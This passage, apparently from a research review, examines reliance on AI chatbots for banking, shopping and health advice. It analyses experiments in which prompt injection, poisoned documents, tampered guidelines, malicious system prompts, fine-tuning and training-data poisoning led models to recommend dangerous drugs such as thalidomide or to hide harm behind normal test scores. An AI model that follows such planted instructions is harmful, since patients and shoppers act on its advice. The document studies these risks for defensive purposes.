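An "interaction" is a loose unit, though. The 30 billion in the release's title covers all of the bank's digital services, and only 16.6 billion of those are logins. The rest are alerts the bank sent. If Erica's total also includes its own unprompted messages, it overstates how much customers asked it. The total also doesn't separate easy requests from risky ones. A customer who checks a balance relies on the bank's database, since the chatbot only passes the number along, but one who asks whether a payment looks genuine relies on the chatbot's judgement, if it offers one. An attacker would most like to mislead the second customer.

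Erica, Bank of America's chatbot, may be gaining new abilities. American Banker's *Nikki Katz's 'Big Year of Scale' at Bank of America*, a profile of the bank's head of digital, calls it "a more fully embedded agent", but that label alone doesn't establish that Erica can move money without a customer's approval.

Customers can use a bank's chatbot heavily without trusting it. The CFPB quotes customers stuck in what it calls "doom loops", in which the chatbot repeats itself and offers no route to a person. One customer expected a late fee because the virtual assistant went in circles on the day a card payment was due. In a survey that the CFPB cites, 80 percent of people who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated, and 78 percent still needed a human afterwards. Many of these people used the chatbot because they had to get past it to reach a person. They may still have depended on it,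 since a customer who can't reach anyone else has to work with what the chatbot tells her.

The CFPB noted in 2023 that people were also asking general chatbots about credit cards, savings accounts, mortgage lenders and personal loans, but it didn't report what share of users did this. A general chatbot can't access a bank account unless the customer gives it access. Some customers now do this by sharing their bank password with an agent, which bypasses any limits the bank has set for its own assistant.

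### Shopping and checkout

In shopping, the biggest changes of 2026 concerned who handles the payment. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. In March 2026, it said that this first version lacked flexibility. Merchants could use their own checkouts again, and ChatGPT would focus on finding products. Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026) lists reported difficulties, including keeping product data accurate and handling baskets with several items.

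OpenAI brought payment back in another form on 13 November 2026, when *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced that the company's personal agents, called dots, could now pay on shops' own websites. The agent never receives the real card number, because the card network supplies a substitute called a payment token. Before each purchase, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves with a face scan or fingerprint, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026).

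The token keeps the card number from the agent, so hostile text can't extract it. The approval screen gives the user a chance to notice an unfamiliar shop or an inflated total. Neither helps much if a seller's text has led the agent to recommend a bad product, because the screen doesn't show the products the agent passed over.

Only a limited group of US subscribers to the ChatGPT Pro plan can use the wallet so far. OpenAI's announcement also mentions 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, which is at most the number who get its product advice. ChatGPT can suggest products to nearly all of these users but can't pay on their behalf. kv.by's *В ChatGPT появилась виртуальная примерочная* describes ChatGPT's newer shopping tools, which show clothes on a user's own photo and save items for later.

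Other companies are trying different rules for AI agents that make payments. The Polish article *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) describes Google's and Walmart's plans.

| | Availability in late 2026 | How a purchase gets approved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | Some US Pro subscribers, from 13 November | The user approves each one. OpenAI plans to allow advance approval within spending limits |
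| Buying in Google's AI Mode and Gemini app | Gradual launch in Canada, from 4 November | The customer pays with Google Pay |
| Walmart's agent profiles | Announced on 21 October, due within a month | The user approves each one by default, or lets the agent spend up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200 |

Walmart's plan goes furthest towards letting agents spend unattended. It raises *u* towards one but caps *H*, much as the $50 limit did in the invented banking example. Walmart also bars agents from changing the payment method and says it may ask for further approval even for purchases below its own limit.

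Perez reports in *ChatGPT's new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* that Amazon bans outside agents and wants shoppers to use its own, Alexa. The blocked agents include Meta's Muse. The ban keeps outside agents away from Amazon's checkout, but it doesn't stop a dishonest seller from writing a listing meant to mislead Alexa.

It is hard to say how many people let an agent buy things. Muse has over 10 million users, and Perez writes that shopping has become one of their main activities, but she also writes that DoorDash and Uber have reported few orders from agents. In a survey by Okta, a company that sells login security, 31 percent of respondents said they would let an agent complete a purchase unchecked. The purchase was hypothetical, and people may be bolder or more careful when using their own card.

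### Traffic from chatbots to shops

There is more data on people who get advice from a chatbot and then buy from the shop themselves. The most widely quoted figures come from Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). On Cyber Monday, the biggest online shopping day in the US, visits to retail sites from AI services rose 91 percent from the year before. These visits ended in a purchase 72 percent more often than visits from other sources, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Each visit also brought in about twice as much revenue.

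Adobe counts a visit as AI traffic when someone clicks a link in an AI service. This method misses shoppers who read a recommendation and then type in the shop's address, and those who decide not to buy because of a chatbot's answer. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) notes that Adobe doesn't give AI's share of all visits or revenue, or name the services it tracked. Adobe also sells a product for monitoring how brands appear in AI answers, so it benefits when retailers take this traffic seriously.

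Quantum Metric, another analytics company, found the opposite. In the five days before Cyber Monday, 3.01 percent of the AI-referred visits it tracked ended in a purchase, against 3.82 percent of all retail visits, according to etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026). That is about a fifth below average, whereas the other company found that chatbot visitors buy 72 percent more often than others. The two companies measured different days and presumably different shops. Some people may also research a product with a chatbot during the week and wait for the discount on Monday. Only figures from both companies for the same shops and days would show whether that explains so large a gap. For now, neither figure is good evidence of how persuasive chatbots are.

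Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, counted 6.6 times as many orders through AI channels over the holiday weekend as in 2025. Without the 2025 count, we can't tell whether that total is large or small. etailment's *US-Weihnachtsgeschäft* (2026) reports that Salesforce forecast AI tools would "influence" $75.8 billion of the week's $357 billion in online sales worldwide, or about 21 percent. Salesforce sells such tools, and "influence" can be interpreted very broadly.

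Even perfect counts of visits and orders wouldn't measure how much shoppers rely on chatbots, because people who click through from one may already have been keen to buy. The counts also don't distinguish sales of good products from sales of worthless ones, so hostile text that gets a chatbot to promote a worthless gadget would improve the figures until buyers returned it.

According to Google, questions to its chatbot Gemini about the quality of offers rose by 190 percent, one of the smaller numbers in etailment's article but one that may matter more here. Some shoppers evidently use a chatbot to check a deal they found elsewhere. If hostile text on the seller's page reaches the chatbot, it can undermine this extra check.

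### Health information

Pollsters have surveyed large samples of the public about health chatbots, which reduces the need to rely on company figures. The polls mostly cover AI tools in general, so they don't measure how many people use ChatGPT Health or the competing health products from several large technology companies. These products let users connect or upload their medical records to get more personal answers, and some of the companies promise not to train their models on the conversations. Most health chatbots only give information and advice, though one in Utah can renew certain prescriptions.

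In May 2026, KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, asked 2,480 adults how often they use AI tools or chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Claude, "to find health information and advice". Seven percent said every day, 13 percent at least once a week and 9 percent at least once a month, for a total of 29 percent who use them at least monthly. The total was 17 percent when KFF asked 2,428 adults in June 2024. The newer poll has a margin of error of three points either way, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the rise.

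Almost all the growth came from people who ask a chatbot about health less than once a day. Daily use rose only from 6 to 7 percent, while weekly use rose from 7 to 13 percent, monthly use from 4 to 9 percent and "occasional" use from 19 to 31 percent. The share who never ask fell from 63 to 41 percent. Occasional users have had less practice at noticing when the chatbot gets things wrong.

Other polls give quite different totals because their questions differed. Between October and December 2025, Gallup surveyed 5,660 adults for the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America, and West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) presents the results. In February and March 2026, KFF (2026) asked 1,343 adults about the past year. In October 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people where they get health information at least sometimes. Swenson and Sanders (2026) give the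 result in round numbers in *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*.

| Poll | Use of AI for health information | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, October 2025 | At least sometimes | About 20% |
| Gallup and West Health, October to December 2025 | In the past 30 days | About 25% |
| KFF, February and March 2026 | In the past year, for physical or mental health | 32% |
| KFF, May 2026 | At least once a month | 29% |
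| KFF, May 2026 | At least occasionally | About 60% |

The last figure is nearly twice the one for the past year, but KFF ran both polls within about three months, so growth can't explain the difference. The wording of the questions may explain it, since someone who once asked about a headache might choose "occasionally" from a list but say no when asked whether she sought advice in the past year. The figures in the middle of the table are more consistent, and "between a quarter and a third of adults" is a fair summary of regular or recent use.

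All the polls probably undercount people's exposure to AI medical answers. In KFF's March report, 68 percent of adults had used a search engine for health information in the past year. Many search engines now put an AI-written summary above the links, as KFF notes, so people can read a language model's medical answer without thinking they have used a chatbot.

### Who replaces a doctor, and who checks

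Many people who use chatbots for health still leave the final decision to a professional. In KFF's March poll, 65 percent of people who had used AI for health named quick information or support as a major reason, and 41 percent wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. More than half of the recent users Gallup surveyed had done research with AI before or after seeing a doctor.

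According to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 42 percent of those who asked a chatbot about physical health didn't follow up with a professional, and neither did 58 percent of those who asked about mental health. These people weren't necessarily replacing their doctor, because some questions, such as how long a cold lasts, don't require an appointment.

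Gallup's question comes closer to measuring whether AI replaces visits to a provider. Of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 14 percent said its information or advice had led them not to see a provider they otherwise would have seen. West Health converts this into "roughly 14 million Americans", but 14 percent of the 66 million users it reports is about 9 million. Some of those visits may have been unnecessary, and 19 percent of users said AI had helped them avoid needless tests or procedures. A poll can't separate these cases from the ones in which the chatbot was wrong, and in many cases the patient can't either.

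A 42-year-old Texan told Swenson and Sanders that she asks ChatGPT about symptoms from her weight-loss injections instead of calling her doctor. An assistant principal in Alabama, who sometimes works 70-hour weeks, uses chatbots to decide whether a health problem warrants time off for an appointment. If a chatbot wrongly reassured either of them, a doctor might hear about the problem late or never.

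Some people turn to AI for health advice because they can't afford a doctor or get an appointment. In KFF's poll, 38 percent of such users under 30 said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6 percent of those aged 50 and over. Gallup found that 32 percent of people earning less than $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2 percent of those earning $180,000 or more. People who are less able to check AI advice with a doctor are therefore more likely to depend on it.

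Polls differ on how much people trust health information from AI. KFF found that 69 percent of those who had used AI for physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to give reliable health information, compared with 18 percent of those who hadn't. Gallup asked recent users about the accuracy of health information from AI, and 33 percent trusted it (4 percent strongly), 34 percent distrusted it and 33 percent did neither. The polls were conducted about two months apart, so the wording probably explains most of the gap. Gallup offered a neutral answer, and people can readily say they trust something "a fair amount". In both polls, many people who used AI for health did not fully trust it.

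Doubt protects people only if it leads them to check, and the polls don't measure how often chatbot users do. KFF's June summary suggests that confident users of social media and AI rarely verify what they read, but KFF (2026) asked about verification only among people who get health information from social media. Of these, 36 percent follow up with a doctor at least most of the time, and 35 percent consult another online source that often. Chatbot users may check more often, perhaps because many have heard that chatbots make things up, or less often, because the answer already looks researched.

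KFF asked all respondents how confident they were that they could tell true health information from false when it comes from a chatbot. Fifty-six percent were at least somewhat confident, rising to 69 percent among monthly users. In 2024, when KFF asked about chatbot information in general, 56 percent were *not* confident. The questions differ, so the results don't establish a trend, but they fit with people growing more comfortable as they use the tools, which could happen without their getting any better at spotting errors. In Gallup's poll, 11 percent of recent users said that AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe, a figure that leaves out any unsafe advice they didn't recognize.

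### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Experiments can measure errors that polls can't, because the experimenters know which answers are wrong. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Nobody attacked the chatbots, so hostile text caused none of the errors in the trial.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a patient should consider. Participants then played the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups had to consult a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used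 whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

The models did well when the researchers gave them the whole scenario, but much of that knowledge never reached the participants' answers.

| Where the researchers looked for a relevant condition | Share of cases in which they found one |
|---|---|
| The model's answer when it received the full scenario | 91 to 99% |
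| The model's side of a conversation with a participant | 66 to 73% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

The first drop came partly from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

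The second drop came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. It suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, slightly more than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

The chatbots gave people no advantage. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with chatbot users. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing the right course of action, and about 43 percent of all answers to that question were right.

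Participants failed to pass on about half of the relevant suggestions they saw, so they would presumably also fail to pass on some suggestions planted by an attacker. *u* for medical advice is therefore probably well below one. But participants showed little ability to tell good suggestions from bad, so a patient who avoided a planted one would mostly do so by luck.

The trial took place between August and October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether higher scores on medical tests will help real users. They also warn against testing with simulated patients. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, and its results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. The participants had no real headache and were paid £2.25, so a frightened patient might read the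 answers more or less carefully than they did.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 300 non-experts would notice bad medical advice. They read answers to medical questions, some from doctors on an online health platform and others from a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants couldn't reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated the inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and often said they would follow them. They only had to say what they would do, so the study measures belief better than behaviour.

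*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study led by Orson Xu that appeared in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with the help of an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13 percent when the tool was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the tool gave bad advice, while medical students deferred to it more than experienced doctors did.

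If both figures are percentage points and the tool is right in a share *p* of cases, lay users gain on average only when

13*p* > 21(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 21/34, or about 62 percent.

A good chatbot might easily help people with ordinary questions. But when an attacker's text fools it, its answer is always wrong, and the average user does worse than if she had never asked.

People also deferred more to the tool when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, and even physicians did this. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash usually hasn't formed a view first, so she is more likely to defer to it.

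These two studies gave participants a different task from the trial by Bean and colleagues, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Bean's participants, who often left good advice out of their answers, had to pull an answer out of a conversation that often offered several possibilities. Participants in the other two studies received one finished answer or verdict. People probably follow a single, fluent recommendation more often than one item in a list. An attacker who can influence the wording would presumably choose the single recommendation.

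Product advice is harder to judge from this evidence. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, few people noticed that researchers had compromised their assistant, which suggests that shoppers would also miss a steered recommendation. The experiment doesn't show how many would buy the product. A retailer could find out by having its assistant recommend a slightly worse product to a random group of shoppers who had agreed to take part in tests, then comparing their purchases and returns with everyone else's. Counting returns separately would show how many buyers noticed the problem only after delivery.

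## Laboratory experiments on medical advice

The wrong answers in the trial by Bean and colleagues were all ordinary errors. Other researchers have since added an attacker and measured how much worse the advice gets. These experiments use invented patients or old, anonymised records, so none of the dangerous advice reached anyone who might have acted on it.

An attack's success rate means little without a comparison group that received no hostile text, because models also make mistakes in medicine when nobody attacks them. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 31 language models on 100 real cases in which family doctors had consulted a specialist. The evaluation found potential for severe harm in up to 22 percent of cases. If hostile text raised such a rate from 20 to 25 percent, most of the potentially harmful answers would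 have occurred without it.

### Orders slipped into a patient's message

The best-known experiment is *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, by Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025). It uses 12 scenarios, each with a substance that the attacker wants the chatbot to recommend. In the mildest, the attacker wants it to suggest red ginseng, a herbal remedy, to a patient with diabetes or high blood pressure. In the worst, the attacker wants it to suggest thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea.

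Each dialogue had six turns. The patient described a complaint, the model assessed it, the patient asked for treatment, the model recommended something, the patient asked whether it was safe, and the model gave follow-up advice. In half the dialogues, software added hostile instructions to the patient's message at the third turn, before the model received it. In seven of the scenarios, the added text used the patient's details to make the product seem reasonable. In the five most dangerous, it included fake evidence, such as an invented guideline under a reputable name.

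The team tested three small, cheap models and ran every scenario three times on each, which gave 108 dialogues with hostile text and 108 without.

| Dialogues with hostile text | Unsafe recommendation at turn 4 | Still there at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

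Without hostile text, the models made an unsafe recommendation in 4 of 108 dialogues, or 3.7 percent. Ordinary error can't explain the 91-point gap between attacked and unattacked dialogues. The persistence figure, however, includes some bad advice at turn 6 that would have appeared without an attack. In the four scenarios about opioid painkillers, such advice appeared in 18 of 36 attacked dialogues and, in a mild form, in 10 of 36 unattacked ones.

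The 94.4 percent success rate also combines very different harms. Ginseng for diabetes counts the same as thalidomide in pregnancy. Ginseng scenarios make up 45 of the 108 dialogues, and the attack succeeded in all of them. On thalidomide, it succeeded in all six dialogues with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini and failed in all three with Claude 3 Haiku. Because results like these were so consistent, the repeats added little. The experiment has 36 combinations of model and scenario, and its evidence is closer to 36 observations than to 108.

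The paper's counts by level of harm don't match its own list of scenarios.

| Level of harm | Scenarios listed | Dialogues that gives | Successes reported | Successes the failures imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3 | 27 | 27 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| High | 4 | 36 | 42 of 45 | 33 of 36 |
| Extremely high | 5 | 45 | 33 of 36 | 42 of 45 |

All six failures came from Claude 3 Haiku. Three were thalidomide dialogues, in the extremely harmful group, and three were about opioids for a cough or flu, in the high group. Taking three from 45 and three from 36 gives the last column, so two figures in the paper seem to be swapped. The 91.7 percent that the abstract gives for extremely harmful advice should then be 93.3 percent. The swap doesn't affect the conclusion, but it matters to anyone quoting the abstract's figure.

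In October 2025 the team tested three flagship models on the thalidomide scenario alone. This time they refined the hostile text and put it at the start of the conversation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. Without the attack, none of the models recommended it. In the one failed attempt, Claude first used the planted material and then corrected itself.

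With only five runs, the true success rates could be well below 100 percent. An attack that works half the time would succeed in all five runs about once in every 32 sets. The results show that a flagship model with modern safety training could repeatedly recommend thalidomide to a pregnant woman. Whether flagships are as easy to fool as small models remains unclear, because the test used a different attack and left out the other 11 scenarios.

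### An attacker who already controls the browser

To make the follow-up realistic, Lee and Jun's team assumed that the patient's browser contained malicious code, for instance in a compromised extension. The code adds hidden instructions to the patient's message before it reaches the model.

This is an odd attacker to study, because code that can change what the patient sends can usually change what she sees as well. It could replace the chatbot's answer with "take thalidomide", even if nobody could fool the model itself. Lee and colleagues themselves mention altered responses as a possible route. Making the model more robust does little to protect a patient whose browser the attacker controls.

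Fooling the model saves the attacker work because the model adapts the false advice to the patient's case and supports it when she asks whether the drug is safe. A fixed replacement text can't do this, but the attacker's code could just as well pass her messages to a model of his own.

The same hostile text might reach the model through a web page or an uploaded document, in which case the attacker needs no access to the patient's computer. This is the case that matters for most patients, but the experiment didn't test it. The models received the hostile text as part of the patient's own message, and developers train models to give the user's requests more weight than anything in a document.

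In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), a different team in Seoul, put hostile instructions either in the user's question or in a document that the model received as reference material, such as a fake guideline update. They tested 13 openly available models, and another language model graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4.

| Place of the hostile text | Severe harm (3 or 4) | At least moderate harm (2 to 4) |
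|---|---|---|
| The user's question | 64.2 to 98.5% | 74.6 to 100% |
| A reference document | 1.6 to 64.1% | 53.1 to 92.2% |

Each range runs from the most robust model to the least. Severe harm was rarer with the document for all 13 models, often by a wide margin. For one mid-sized version of Alibaba's Qwen, the rate was 68.7 percent by the first route and 1.6 percent with the document. So the 94.4 percent from the JAMA Network Open experiment is probably a poor guide to what a hostile web page could do.

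Even through the document route, every model gave at least moderately harmful answers more than half the time. Lee, Jang and Choi describe many of these answers as flawed in framing or citation rather than as dangerous instructions to a patient.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the route, because the two routes used different questions, some from medical exams and some from research abstracts. The grading model also returned verdicts in an unusable format about 27 percent of the time, and the team counted all of these as unsafe. This is cautious for a safety test, but it probably makes the absolute rates too high. Every model in the document test received a poisoned document, whereas an attacker outside the laboratory first has to get his page fetched. The factor *e* in the expected-loss formula accounts for this step.

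### False facts without any orders

Hostile text can mislead a model without giving it an instruction, by stating something false that the model then builds on. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York, using 300 medical cases written with one invented detail in each. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* lists examples, including a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". When asked about Helkand disease, which is also invented, a chatbot called it a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea.

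The team ran the cases on six models under three conditions, for 5,400 answers in all, and counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. Failure rates ran from 50 to 82 percent. In one condition, the researchers added a short warning to the prompt that some of the information might be wrong. They later repeated the test on GPT-5, as Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) report in *New Model, Old Risks?*

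| | Failures without a warning | Failures with it | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 88% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o by default but much better once warned. This suggests that it can recognise most of the invented terms as fake but usually accepts them when a user mentions them. If so, the weakness comes less from gaps in medical knowledge than from how developers train a model to treat users' claims, and an operator can easily reduce it by adding a warning. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

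The warning may also do harm. Medicine is full of real terms that sound made up, and a model warned about errors may reject those too. A patient with a rare disease would then get worse answers. The 7.67 percent figure would be more convincing if reported with a count of the real rare terms that the warned model rejected.

Mount Sinai's researchers call prompts containing invented medical terms "adversarial hallucination attacks", but most such terms probably come from people who misheard a doctor, which is an ordinary error. An attacker could exploit the same weakness deliberately. For instance, a company could make up a vitamin deficiency, sell a cure for it and wait for worried customers to ask a chatbot about it. The company would not need to give the model hidden instructions.

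The failure rate also doesn't measure how often patients would be harmed, because a model that explains a nonexistent test may still tell a man with chest pain to go to hospital.

False statements do more damage when they replace true ones in a source the model relies on. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a patient's case and two versions of a guideline excerpt, one authentic and one with a single change, such as a deleted drug warning or an altered dose. The models had to choose the more trustworthy version, and they picked the tampered one in 40.6 percent of 10,500 choices.

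The models picked the untampered excerpt only slightly more often than the 50 percent expected by chance. They mostly chose whichever excerpt came first, rejecting the tampered version 82.3 percent of the time when it was second but only 36.7 percent when it was first. In two thirds of the wrong choices, the model's explanation described the two excerpts as equivalent.

The changes that would hurt a patient most were the hardest for models to detect. Models chose the tampered guideline in 61.7 percent of cases where it lacked a drug warning, but in only 11.9 percent where its label marked it as out of date. These figures are less reliable than the overall one, because the paper's breakdown by type adds up to 12,002 choices instead of 10,500. The pattern still makes sense, because the label is in the text, whereas noticing a missing warning requires knowing that it should be there.

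The test is also rather artificial. The models couldn't look anything up or decline to choose, and no doctors did the same task for comparison. A hurried doctor might also miss a deleted line. But doctors normally get their guidelines from a source they trust, and an operator can give a chatbot a trusted source too by controlling who may edit its library. This protects patients better than relying on the model to spot a forgery.

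### A dishonest developer

A health chatbot's developer, as well as an outsider, may try to deceive patients, perhaps to sell drugs or scans. Patients can't see the system prompt, so they have no way to know whether it contains instructions to mislead them.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested two attacks such a developer could carry out. The first adds a malicious instruction to the hidden prompt. The second uses *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, here ones with harmful answers. The researchers had GPT-4 summarise 1,200 discharge notes from a public database of anonymised intensive-care records, and used 1,000 for training and about 200 for testing. The attacks were meant to make the model talk patients out of a COVID-19 vaccine, recommend a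 dangerous combination of drugs, and order unnecessary scans.

| GPT-4o's advice on the test patients | Normal | Malicious prompt | Fine-tuned on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the vaccine | 88% | 6% | 20% |
| Recommends the dangerous combination | 1% | 61% | 60% |
| Recommends an MRI scan | 30% | 94% | 97% |

Other models behaved similarly. The resulting advice included ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers, each with a plausible medical justification.

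The result for the malicious prompt is less surprising given that the prompt came from the developer, whose instructions a chatbot is supposed to follow. Most of the time, the models followed those instructions at the expense of the patient's safety. The experiment provides little evidence about prompt injection by strangers, because nobody had to trick the models into confusing data with instructions. The attack also depended on the prompt's wording fitting the patients. When the team moved from hospital notes to published case reports, which often describe how the treatment turned out, GPT-4 mostly continued to recommend the vaccine.

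The results behind the normal column differed widely between models. With no attack, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every test patient, while one version of Meta's Llama 2 recommended it for 8 percent of them. A developer's innocent choice of model could affect the advice a patient gets about vaccination as much as an attack.

A buyer can't easily tell that someone has fine-tuned a model to do harm. The researchers tested the altered versions of GPT-4o on three standard sets of medical questions and reported that these versions scored about the same as those trained on clean answers. That is roughly right, but not for every pair. The version trained to recommend the dangerous drugs got 61.2 percent on one set, while its clean counterpart got 67.7 percent, a gap about three times what chance would normally produce. A hospital that downloads a model wouldn't see such a drop, because it has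 no clean version to compare the model with.

The team also tried rewording the input before passing it to the model. This lowered the success rate of the malicious prompt by an average of 33 points for GPT-4o but only 6 for Llama 3.3. An attacker who fine-tunes a model can make this defence much less effective by including reworded examples in the training data.

Someone with access to the model's internals can corrupt it without training examples. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, published in 2024, describes how researchers planted false medical facts by changing 1.1 percent of a model's weights, the numbers set during training. They checked 1,025 false facts, and the model performed about as well as before on other medical tasks. Strictly speaking, this isn't adversarial text, because the model is given nothing to read. As with fine-tuning,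 the hospital's precaution is to get models from a supplier it trusts.

### Poison in the training text

Even an honest supplier trains models on text that other people wrote, and some of those people may be hostile. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack by planting false medical statements in The Pile, a large public collection of training text, and training models on the result.

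The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that false text made up only 0.001 percent of the experiment's training data, or one word in 100,000. Harmful answers to questions designed to provoke them rose by 4.8 percent, but scores on standard language tests didn't change. The review describes the whole process as cheap and technically simple.

The 4.8 percent increase in harmful answers is also small, though news of this experiment tends to stress the 0.001 percent. If it is a relative increase, a model that had given harmful answers to 20 percent of such questions would now give them to about 21 percent. Prompt attacks raised the rate from 4 percent to 94 percent. However, poisoning reaches every user of the model, so although *a* is low in the expected-loss formula, *e* is close to one for anyone who asks about the poisoned topic.

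Yang, Jin and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their fine-tuning attack got steadily stronger as the share of harmful examples grew and needed a large share to work well. But Yang's team was trying to reverse a model's advice for nearly every patient, while Alber's team measured a slight shift. The shares also aren't comparable, because a tiny part of a web-sized collection can contain more text than a thousand short answers.

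Alber's team edited the collection directly, whereas an attacker outside the laboratory would have to publish false pages and hope that a developer collects them. According to the paper's supplement, most of the medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed, a database of research papers. This is somewhat reassuring, because outsiders can't post whatever they like there. But the names of particular drugs are among the rarest terms, which is a concern because there are presumably fewer true claims about a rare drug to outweigh a false one.

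Exam scores don't show whether a model has been poisoned, so Alber and colleagues checked its answers. They compared the claims in each answer with a *knowledge graph*, a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and symptoms. This caught 91.9 percent of the harmful answers, and about one in five of the answers it flagged was a false alarm. The method suits medicine because so much medical knowledge is already in such databases. It works whatever the source of a false claim, so it should also catch some errors that poisoning didn't cause.

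Doctors who read only a model's answer may miss that it was manipulated. Hauke and colleagues hid instructions in discharge letters and scans to make a model leave out a patient's illness, and two physicians flagged almost none of the resulting answers. Software that checks claims against a database would also have trouble, because an answer that omits an illness may contain no false claim.

### Old models and new ones

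Today's leading chatbots use newer models than any that these teams attacked. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku were released in 2023 and 2024. The flagship models in the thalidomide test came out in 2025, as did GPT-5, which was in the test of invented terms. The studies published in 2026 also used older models, most of them openly available.

Whether newer models are safer depends on the attack. Yang and colleagues found GPT-4o no more robust than GPT-4, and Llama 3.3 easier to manipulate than Llama 2. They suggest that developers have improved the models' training data and size without changing the basic design that the attacks exploit. A model that follows instructions better will also follow a dishonest developer's instructions better, which may partly explain these results. In the guideline test, models that reason step by step before answering chose correctly 71.2 percent of the time,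 compared with 57.4 percent for the others, but the test included only three reasoning models.

The most relevant evidence on newer models comes from outside medicine. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, only 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded against even the weakest model, a far lower rate than in the JAMA Network Open dialogues. However, the entrants faced a harder task, since they generally had to hide the attack as well, and a harmful sentence about a drug may be easier to obtain than a harmful action. A leading chatbot that reads a hostile health page in late 2026 will probably resist far more often than 6 percent of the time, but we won't know how much more often until someone runs the medical scenarios on current models.

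Old models can also stay in use for years. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not an open one that people have already downloaded. A clinic that doesn't want to send records to an outside company has a good reason to keep using a downloaded model, and it might choose one with extra medical training, expecting it to be safer. Of the six medical models that Lee, Jang and Choi tested, five gave severely harmful answers to between 88 and 98.5 percent of the hostile questions. All seven general-purpose models gave such answers less often.

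## Laboratory experiments on shopping and payment agents

Every seller has a reason to influence a shopping assistant, and much of that influence is legitimate. Recommending thalidomide in pregnancy is always a failure, but a shopping agent that picks a well-described kettle may have chosen well. Experiments on shopping agents therefore have to distinguish hostile instructions from ordinary marketing that also influences the agent. False claims are hard to place in either category.

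### Moving a product up the list

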